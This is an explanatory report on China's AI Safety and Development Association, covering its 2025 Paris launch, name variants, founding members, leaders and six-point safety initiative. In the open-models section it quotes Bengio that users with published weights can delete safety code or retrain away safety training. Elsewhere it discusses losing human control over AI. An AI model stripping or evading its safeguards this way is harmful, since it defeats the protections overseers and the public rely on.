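# The China AI Safety and Development Association: Its Role Between Diplomacy and Industry

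## What is an AI safety institute, and what is China's version of one?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks that work on AI. It launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an early account from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, quotes the association's website, which gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". By July 2026 its stated purpose was wider. After the association held a workshop in Shanghai that month, Tsinghua University's Institute for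 AI International Governance wrote in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that the association would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and facilitate international dialogue.

The most detailed outside study of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it in June 2025. Some sources give that month as the association's founding date, including *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI research non-profit MIRI, but the association was founded four months earlier, in February 2025.

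### What the institutes are for

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended and signed the resulting declaration. The signatories defined the "frontier" of AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). This definition contains no fixed size or score, so the models it covers change as the technology improves.

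The signatories worried that people might misuse such a model on purpose, or that the model might behave in ways its makers did not intend and could not control. Catastrophic risk covers the most severe harms of either kind. Singer and colleagues give AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over advanced systems as examples, and distinguish them from harms that AI already causes, such as privacy violations, biased decisions and abusive images. In mid-2025, they called the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing.

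An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies such risks and works to reduce them. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written before the association existed, notes that some institutes focus on research and others on recommending guidelines, and that their funding differs widely. Still, most institutes claim some version of the same three tasks.

The first is evaluation and research. An evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can help a user mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The UK AI Safety Institute listed this function first, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* commits it to assessing new models before and after their release and to pursuing basic research. The second is standards, meaning common procedures and guidelines for developers and testers, which may be voluntary or may feed into law.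 The third is international exchange, meaning the sharing of methods and findings with foreign counterparts. The British institute's founding list, set out in Buckley (2024), *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, included information exchange but not standards, while the American and Japanese institutes worked on standards from early on.

The association's July 2026 description matches this list almost item for item. The wording of February 2025 covered only the last of the three.

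### A new office or a network

Governments have built these institutes in two ways. One is to create a new government office, as Britain did. Its institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and then became the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States announced its institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" and describe them as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

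Canada, France and India instead spread the mandate over several existing organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. China did the same. Some countries fall in between, such as Singapore, whose government gave the role to a research centre it already had.

During the Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who leads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, was asked why China had chosen a network. The centre's summary of her remarks, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), gives her answer in Chinese and English. She said that many government departments, institutions and companies in China already work on AI safety, and that a network allows everyone to take part, share knowledge and join in international dialogue. However, the eight founding members include no company. Singer and colleagues offer a more political explanation. They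 argue that several Chinese institutions had a claim to the role, and that a coalition spared the government from choosing among them while leaving it free to change course later. The two explanations are compatible, but Fu was explaining a project she supported, while the Carnegie researchers were inferring motives from outside.

A new office normally comes with its own staff and money, whereas a network can exist without either. As of October 2025, the association had no dedicated staff and no separate budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Credit is also harder to assign in a network. If a member university publishes a safety test, that may be the network's work or something the university would have done anyway. Araujo and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 with the "Chinese AI Safety Network", an earlier and separate body whose website listed projects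 without making clear whether the network had contributed to them.

The association is closer to the older institutes than to the other networks in its stated concern about extreme risks from AI. When France and India announced their networks in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The document that the association presented in Paris a few weeks later includes a proposal for early warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Singer and colleagues conclude that China combined the newer network structure with the concern that had motivated the first institutes. The founding document is evidence that the members were willing to endorse this concern, but not that they had done any work on it.

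### One body, several names

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China Artificial Intelligence Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English name omits "research", replaces "network" with "association", and puts safety before development.

The English name has also varied, even among people close to the project. In February 2025, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University put "Development" before "Safety" in the headline of *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), but reversed the two words in the closing paragraph. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), an article for the *South China Morning Post*, used "network" where the website had "association".

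| English name | Who used it, and when |
|---|---|
| China AI Development and Safety Research Network | DigiChina, as a literal translation, February 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | The association's website, February 2025; the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, July 2026 |
| China AI Development and Safety Association | The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, in its headline of 12 February 2025 |
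| AI Safety and Development Network | Fu, February 2025 |
| Chinese AI Safety and Development Network | The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, 15 February 2025 |
| China AI Development and Safety Network | An anonymous website with the same Chinese name, online by September 2024 |

The last entry can mislead anyone searching the record. DigiChina found that website in the Internet Archive, and it named no person or organisation. In early November 2024, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced an institute.

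Singer and colleagues suggest that the word order may be meaningful. On their reading, the founders stressed safety for foreign audiences and kept development first at home, where economic growth is the government's main interest in AI. They quote no founder to back this interpretation, but the launch document gives it some support. In its opening paragraph, the Chinese text refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on AI "development and safety governance", while the English text has only "AI safety and governance". However, the mixed usage on Tsinghua's launch page does not look like a careful messaging plan.

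Each version of the name also has a plainer explanation. Xi Jinping regularly stresses the balance between development and security, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, call for equal emphasis on the two. Xi spoke of both again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as China Economic Review reported in *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A Chinese institution that put both words in its title was following official language. The English name had to make clear to foreigners that this was the Chinese "AI safety institute", and the association's web domain contains the letters "aisi".

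Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of national institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China as a member. That group has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so the two names would no longer clash. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members at the time of the change, not including China. "Association" may still mislead English readers, because it suggests a body with officers and a constitution, which the Chinese word, *wangluo* ("network"), does less strongly. In February 2025, DigiChina could find neither a director nor a confirmed secretariat.

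### The two meanings of *anquan*

The word "safety" is harder to translate. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety, roughly protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security, protection from enemies and attackers. National security is *guojia anquan* and cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*. A Chinese speaker can use *anquan* for both the "Safety" in Britain's AI Safety Institute and the "Security" that replaced it in the institute's name in February 2025.

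Translators have to choose "safety" or "security" each time *anquan* appears, and their choices vary in the association's own documents. In the fifth proposal of its launch document, the English text refers to AI "safety" in one sentence and "AI security research networks" in the next, though the Chinese uses *anquan* for both. In February 2025, the association's website called the foreign bodies it hopes to work with "AI security research institutions", while Tsinghua's text of July 2026 called them "AI safety research institutions". Someone reading only the English might mistake this for a change of policy.

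*Anquan* also has a history in Chinese regulation that the English term "AI safety" lacks. One of the association's members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before an international field of AI safety had taken shape. Over the following years, Chinese regulators focused mainly on keeping AI output from undermining the Communist Party's control of information, which Singer and colleagues call "content security." The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content.

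If a British and a Chinese official signed a statement in favour of "AI safety testing", they could, in good faith, understand it differently. The British official might have in mind a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. In the Chinese text, the same phrase could cover a test of whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers about politics. If a later report said that Chinese models had passed their *anquan* evaluations, readers would learn little from it unless they knew which risks the testers had looked for.

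The meaning of *anquan* is not always ambiguous. According to DigiChina, it clearly means "AI safety" in the setting of the international summits, and speakers can also remove the doubt by naming the danger. At the July 2026 workshop, for example, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and one of the association's leading figures, listed misuse, loss of control over long-running systems and the erosion of human thinking. In his speech that month, Xi spoke of strengthening "the line of security" and, more specifically, in the same sentence, of keeping AI "always under human control", according to the English version that MIRI quotes.

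### Representing, testing and regulating

A country's AI institute may represent it abroad, test models, or regulate the companies that build them, and it can do one of these without the others. The European Union's AI Office does all three. It regulates companies, evaluates general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. The British institute tests models and deals with foreign counterparts, but Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had no regulatory powers.

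Only the first function was well documented for the Chinese association when Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025. They found that the association did not test frontier models itself and showed few signs of taking on domestic duties. In Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an observer at the summit had predicted that the association would mainly represent China in dialogue. He thought a testing role depended on the country's complicated regulatory landscape and was unlikely in the short term.

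The July 2026 promise to advance "research on frontier AI safety evaluation" is closer to testing, but researching how to evaluate models is different from examining a particular company's model before its public release. The association hosted that workshop, but the presentations also came from its members. Yao described evaluation tools built by a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety practices.

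Power over developers comes from legal authority, which in China belongs to government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. This authority is separate from the ability to test models, so a regulator can block a release without running its own tests, and a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in a model may be unable to delay its release.

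## How did the association come to be launched at the Paris summit?

The Chinese association launched in Paris fifteen months after the first AI safety institutes were announced at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In between, other governments formed an international network without China, and several groups inside China put themselves forward as the country's national institute.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

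The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit despite considerable controversy at home. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics and spoke at the opening session on 1 November. China had published its own statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, only weeks before the summit. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the delegation called for cooperation between countries and more representation of developing countries in AI governance. The association's launch document also called for cooperation, and for leading AI countries to help others build their ability to govern AI.

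Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the summit. The declaration that China signed there committed its signatories to supporting "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", as quoted by DigiChina. A network had been formed a year later, but China was not a member.

The separation began at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Chinese representatives attended, but China did not join the countries that agreed in the Seoul Statement to develop a network of safety institutes. The US Commerce Department convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, but China was not a member.

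DigiChina collected three explanations for China's absence that observers offered privately. China might have been slow to create an institute because of friction between government departments or because it had no precedent for one. The organisers might have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials might have held back an announcement for fear of embarrassment if no invitation followed. DigiChina did not choose among these, but it thought China was left out at least partly because it had no institute.

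There is some reason to doubt that this was the main obstacle. France was a founding member in November 2024, yet Singer and colleagues date the announcement of its institute to January 2025. A country could apparently join before announcing an institute if the other members wanted it to.

Many on the Chinese side thought China had been deliberately excluded. Geopolitechs reported after the Paris summit that, in the Chinese delegation's view, the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model evaluations within the West, though its members also included Kenya and Singapore. These shared tests could in practice become a form of regulation that China had no part in writing. Some Chinese experts also feared that China would respond by building a rival system.

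### The candidates inside China

In June 2024, the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) included a panel of Chinese and Western speakers on AI safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, raised the subject of a Chinese AI safety institute, and several of the Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Singer and colleagues treat this as the first indication that one might emerge.

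A much more authoritative signal came in July at the Third Plenum, where the Communist Party's leadership set out its economic and social programme for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It listed this goal with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks the system should address. The official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province later went further in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

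The decision called for a system of supervision, which is work for regulators, and did not mention an institute that would test models or meet foreign counterparts. Supporters of a Chinese institute could still reasonably be encouraged by it. Singer and colleagues say only that some people read it as a sign that top leaders were interested in frontier safety.

Local governments acted first. Shanghai set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing followed in September, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. By the end of the year, Concordia had seen no further news of the Shanghai body. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance calls itself "Beijing-AISI" and serves as a safety institute for the municipality. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences'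 Institute of Automation.

Zeng had more than one project under way. He had announced the "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly analogous to a safety institute. The latter name is a word-for-word translation of the association's current Chinese name. The anonymous website with the same Chinese name was also online by September.

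The name was therefore in circulation about five months before the launch. It is less certain that the plan was already the one the founders announced in Paris, because neither the slide nor the website shows who had agreed to join or whether the government had approved anything. Singer and colleagues describe a period of rumour in which Chinese institutions seemed to be debating the body's form and leadership, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

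Foreign researchers were trying to work out whom to talk to in China. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), searched public sources for government-linked Chinese organisations doing work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes. According to a note added in August 2025, the paper had already described most of the institutions in the new association. The founders therefore mostly brought together organisations that outsiders had already recognised as possible counterparts.

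The subject gained political weight in early 2025. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that drivers can't accelerate confidently on a motorway if the brakes are not under control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected danger. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which convinced many foreign observers that Chinese developers could compete at the frontier.

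The association first came to wider notice through a website. On 6 February, five days before the launch, DigiChina described the site as English-only, with many broken links. The official list of side events for the Paris summit billed the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

### The launch on 11 February 2025

The association first appeared in public at an official side event on the second day of the summit. It was the formal host, while the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event. The Tsinghua institute gave the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Singer and colleagues give a different title, "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which is also most of the title of the document the association presented. Both fit the programme, as speakers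 discussed industrial uses of AI and the possible loss of control over it.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua institute's dean, chaired the meeting. He introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with other such institutes, and linked it to the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the organisers, reported more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations at the venue and more than 140,000 online viewers.

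Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, praised DeepSeek for showing how to build large models cheaply, then argued that international cooperation on safety already had a sound foundation. Tang Jie, another Tsinghua computer scientist, described five levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can think as humans do. The levels ran from pretraining on language, through alignment and reasoning, to self-learning, self-perception and consciousness. He placed current systems at the boundary between the second and third levels. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, described plans for AI legislation. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory under China's industry ministry, spoke about AI in farming and health care, and Wei Liang, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, listed Chinese plans and standards.

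The two foreign speakers whose remarks the organisers reported at length were more specific about extreme risks. Tegmark, who had prompted the discussion at the BAAI conference eight months earlier, proposed that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as medicines and nuclear facilities do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that the United Nations had a limited role. He thought that managing the danger of losing control over frontier systems depended mainly on coordination among the few countries that have the technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key to that coordination.

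Several kinds of official support were visible in Paris, but none amounted to a public endorsement. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, far outranked the vice minister at Bletchley. State media covered the association's launch widely. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), a regulatory trade press report, called the association "semi-governmental". But the claim of government support came from the founders, and Concordia noted in its newsletter on the first quarter of 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly confirmed it.

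### The six-point initiative

At the event, the association presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development" in Chinese and English. The initiative first encourages institutes, international organisations, companies, civil groups and individuals to work together, then makes six proposals. These place very different demands on the three groups that matter most for frontier AI.

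| Proposal | Governments | Safety institutes and researchers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A global framework | Consult through the United Nations; be able to curb dangerous models | Lead dialogue on common risks and share good practice | No specific request |
| 2. Misuse | Act together against disinformation and against terrorist and criminal use | No specific request | No specific request |
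| 3. Major risks | Agree on risks and red lines with scientists; spend more on safety research | Build scientific consensus on risks and red lines | No specific request |
| 4. Transparency | Share information on standards, rules and research | Share the same information | Share the same information |
| 5. Technical safeguards | Make AI safer and more controllable; support research networks and expert panels | Exchange research and tools | No specific request |
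| 6. Capacity-building | Help countries with less developed AI, including with platforms for safety testing | No specific request | No specific request |

Some requests are addressed only to "the international community", and the table lists these under governments because only governments could carry them out. Companies have the lightest duties. The fourth proposal, the only one that mentions enterprises, calls for cooperation and information sharing. The initiative contains no request that developers test a model before release, publish the results, or stop work if a test goes badly.

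The third proposal contains the initiative's strongest language. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could bring catastrophe or threaten human survival. An early warning threshold is a measurable level of ability below the point of real danger. For example, if testers found that a model could carry out most of the steps of a major cyberattack, they would alert governments and developers while there was still time to act. A threshold needs an agreed test, someone to run it and a planned response when a model reaches it, but the initiative specifies none of these.

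The Chinese version is weaker on this point because it mentions only early warning about such systems, not thresholds. The fifth proposal is stronger in Chinese, with a global group of experts on identifying risks and on "testing and evaluation", where the English has only "assessment". In the second proposal, only the English includes a promise to combat "the manipulation of public opinion". These differences do not change the overall direction, but anyone who cites the thresholds as a Chinese commitment is relying on a word that appears only in the English.

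Scientists connected with the association had been discussing red lines for some time. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that in March 2024 BAAI helped host a meeting in Beijing at which Yao and leading Western scientists called for red lines in AI development to prevent catastrophic and existential risks. Xue also took part. The third proposal put their concern into a document backed by eight major Chinese institutions.

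The first proposal is more cautious about international politics. It makes the United Nations the central forum, as China usually prefers, and gives the safety institutes a supporting role in dialogue and the exchange of good practice. This would let China work with the institutes without accepting that their network, which it could not join, should set the rules. Cass-Beggs had suggested a different order of importance when speaking on the same stage.

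The initiative is non-binding. It uses the verbs "encourage", "support", "call on" and "urge", and its six proposals include no deadlines, compliance checks or penalties. The association could not have imposed any, because it has no legal power over governments or companies.

### Fu Ying and the dispute over open models

On 10 February, the day before the association's launch, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying told an audience in Paris about it. She was speaking on a panel organised by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, was also on the panel. He had led the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

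BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu teased Bengio, thanking him for a "very, very long" report and admitting that she had not finished the Chinese translation, which she said came to about 400 pages. She also joked about the name of the AI Safety Institute, explaining that there were plenty of institutes already and that "network" put the emphasis on collaboration. The Center for International Security and Strategy, which she leads, left the jokes out of the account it published five days later, although the Chinese version calls the discussion serious but not without humour.

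Her main argument was political. She said people in China worry about AI on two levels, the risks of present applications and the possible risks of future systems, and that conflict between countries was a third. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in 2019 that people could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, but that the machines would be more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other. She blamed the poor state of relations on American efforts to block Chinese technology. Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* also quotes her as saying that many people were not optimistic about cooperation between the two countries.

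On 12 February the *South China Morning Post* published an English article based on these remarks, in which Fu repeated that the network had government support and was equivalent to other countries' safety institutes. In the centre's account, Fu said that China pays close attention to discussions of the risks of AGI. The newspaper printed "generative AI" instead, which would mean the chatbots and image generators already in use. The difference matters to anyone using the article as evidence of Chinese concern about extreme risks. The newspaper's wording is probably an editing error, because the Chinese text spells out the term for artificial general intelligence.

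Fu and Bengio disagreed most clearly about open-source models, which developers publish for others to download, run and modify. Most leading Chinese developers released their models this way at the time, and DeepSeek had just shown how much they could achieve by doing so. Fu accepted that openness carries risks but argued that it lets many people find and repair faults quickly, while large companies' closed models give outsiders little to inspect. "The lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous," the BBC quotes her as saying.

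Bengio replied that criminals could misuse what everyone can download, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. He explained his position more fully in a talk later in 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying that publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has both benefits and risks. It speeds up research, including his own group's safety work, and spreads power more widely. But a user who has the weights can delete the code that enforces safety conditions, or retrain the model until its safety training has no effect. He argued that once a model with dangerous abilities is published, no one can keep it from people who want to use them. He added that the very powerful models he feared most in such hands did not exist yet.

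Fu's argument applies while developers can still fix a model's faults, and Bengio's applies once the model's abilities are themselves the danger. Both could be right about the models of early 2025. Bengio's objection becomes harder to answer as models become more capable, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that others already hold.

This is also a problem for the association's own initiative. In its first proposal, the association says that the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and the Chinese text refers specifically to their distribution. That is close to impossible once a company has published a model's weights, though it is possible while the company keeps the model on its own servers. A serious policy on dangerous models would therefore need a rule for when a developer should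 not publish the weights, and neither Fu's remarks nor the six proposals include one.

### Why did Beijing support it?

The evidence is strongest for the simplest motive, a wish to join international discussions from which China risked being excluded. The association's stated purpose was dialogue with foreign institutes, its website was in English, and its founders launched it at a summit abroad. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They say "likely" because the exact relationship between the government and the association was unclear to them.

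The plan for the association probably dates from a time when membership in the network looked more valuable. The association's name was in use by September 2024, when the network was still preparing for its first meeting and few people could have predicted that its leading members would be losing interest in safety by the time China launched the association. On the day of the launch, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final statement, which China did sign.

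The initiative's reference to catastrophic and existential risks is easier to understand as the work of people who believed in those risks than as the result of a wish for a seat, because China could have left them out, as France and India had just done. In May 2023, before any safety institute existed, leading Chinese academics signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao told an audience in Shanghai in July 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In September he joined a meeting in Venice that called for urgent global cooperation on AI safety, as Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reports.

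These are the views of scientists, and the government's are harder to establish. The Third Plenum decision put AI among serious threats to public safety, but the official explanation had little to do with extinction. Ding's speech in Davos came closer to the scientists' concerns, though the danger he named was uncontrolled competition between countries, and that warning also suited China's case against American export controls. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology. Concern about catastrophe probably explains why Yao, Xue and others pushed for a Chinese institute, but it explains less well why the state let them have one.

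The rivalry between Chinese institutions helps to explain the delay and the loose structure. Geopolitechs suggested that the network form might reflect a lack of unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government had perhaps either not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. The facts also fit the more flattering argument that Beijing was keeping its options open. Neither explains the decision to launch the association in Paris, since a government that wanted only to avoid choosing could have kept waiting.

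The network still involved a choice. DigiChina noticed that the member list included neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor its Shanghai counterpart, the two bodies that local governments had created for this kind of work. Zeng's other employer, the Institute of Automation, was a founding member, so the project still had access to his expertise. He was in Paris that week, and when ap Dafydd (2025) interviewed him for the state broadcaster CGTN in *Paris AI Summit*, the caption listed his posts at the Institute of Automation and on a UN advisory body, but not the Beijing institute.

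## Who belongs to the association, who leads it and who backs it?

Eight institutions founded the association, and the same eight appear in a list that Tsinghua University published in July 2026. Some are under a ministry and, as DigiChina pointed out, all are subject to state supervision.

### The eight founders

| Institution | Type | Parent body or backing | What it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Ministry of Education | Technical and policy research, advice to government, foreign contacts |
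| Peking University | University | Ministry of Education | Academic research; its specific role is unclear |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on brain-inspired AI, ethics and governance |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Laboratory | State-backed | Technical research, model testing, meetings of Chinese and foreign scientists |
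| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Laboratory | State-backed | Technical safety research, model testing |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Laboratory | State-backed | Technical research; joint organiser of the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank and testing body | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Model testing, standards, policy advice, links to companies |
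| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank and industry-support body | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Research for government, support for industry bodies |

The association's eight members are less independent of one another than their number suggests. CAICT and CCID belong to the same ministry, and Andrew Yao leads both the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and one of the main AI institutes at Tsinghua.

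There is no public evidence of a ninth member as of July 2026, but the official lists may be incomplete. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University ended its February 2025 list with "etc." and introduced its July 2026 list with "including". The earlier list also names the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the later one names only its Institute of Automation, and the two lists translate CCID's name so differently that readers could mistake it for two organisations. The Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the association's workshop in July 2026, but the Tsinghua institute does not list it among the founders.

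Singer and colleagues call CCID the association's most surprising participant, because it has little connection to AI specifically and had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy. The centre does research and technical work for the government and provides support services to industry bodies. It describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn joint military and civilian innovations into products.

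They guess that CCID might be there to coordinate and support the network, as it seems to do for industry associations, or to represent industrial development as a balance to the members concerned with safety.

Little evidence has emerged since to support the first guess. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and CCID did not co-host the July 2026 workshop. The second guess fits a body with "development" in its name. CCID's head, Zhang Li, also appeared at a session on development and safety that the association organised at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. That fits the second guess too, but one appearance is weak evidence, and it would be unsurprising if either guess were right.

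### Companies and their indirect ties

The eight include no company that develops frontier models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Zhipu AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, including SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model it presented in July 2025, but it is a state-backed laboratory, not a company.

Companies can take part in the association's activities without being members, and some sent people to the July 2026 workshop, which had more than 70 participants. Fu said in Paris that a network lets everyone take part, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), and she wrote in a newspaper article that the network "enables every stakeholder to participate". These statements could suggest that companies belong to the association, but they don't establish membership.

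The association's most useful link to developers is probably through CAICT, which works with a Chinese industry consortium called the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Accounts of how closely the two are connected vary. Concordia AI writes that the alliance "works closely with" CAICT, Singer and colleagues write that the industry ministry guides it, and AI Frontiers describes it as "a part of CAICT". These descriptions are compatible, since CAICT itself belongs to the ministry, and under any of them CAICT has a regular channel to large developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 companies that signed safety commitments issued by the alliance in December 2024, two months before the association existed. However, joining the alliance or signing its commitments does not make a company a member of the association.

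Other members also work alongside companies. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that a Chinese cybersecurity association set up a committee on AI security governance in October 2023. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were among the companies that initiated it, and BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among its 58 founding members. Such committees let researchers and companies regularly discuss the same problems, but they have no formal connection with the China AI Safety and Development Association.

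Some ties to companies are personal. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers, grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019. Tang Jie, who spoke at the Paris launch, co-founded Zhipu, though the organisers' account describes him only as a Tsinghua professor. Tsinghua also runs the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates go on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Former students may listen to their old professors, but that gives the association no say in how those students run their companies.

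### Who speaks for it?

The association had not announced a director when DigiChina examined its website in February 2025, but the site listed ten "experts" without giving their roles. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described the people featured on the site as leaders and named Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zeng Yi. It is unclear whether they make decisions for the association or mainly lend it their expertise and reputations.

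Fu Ying announced the association to an international audience, but Singer and colleagues noted in June 2025 that its website did not mention her. Four months later, the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that she had served as its "primary public spokesperson". They did not make clear whether the website had added her by then.

**Andrew Yao** is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which runs the Yao Class, and heads the university's newer college of AI. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter in 2024 praising his scientific work. In July 2025, Yao and several foreign guests, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, discussed AI safety and other topics with Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. Yao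 is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks.

**Xue Lan** works mainly on policy. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. In 2024, he, Yao and others published an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He is also dean of the Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua that draws about 80 per cent of its students from outside China.

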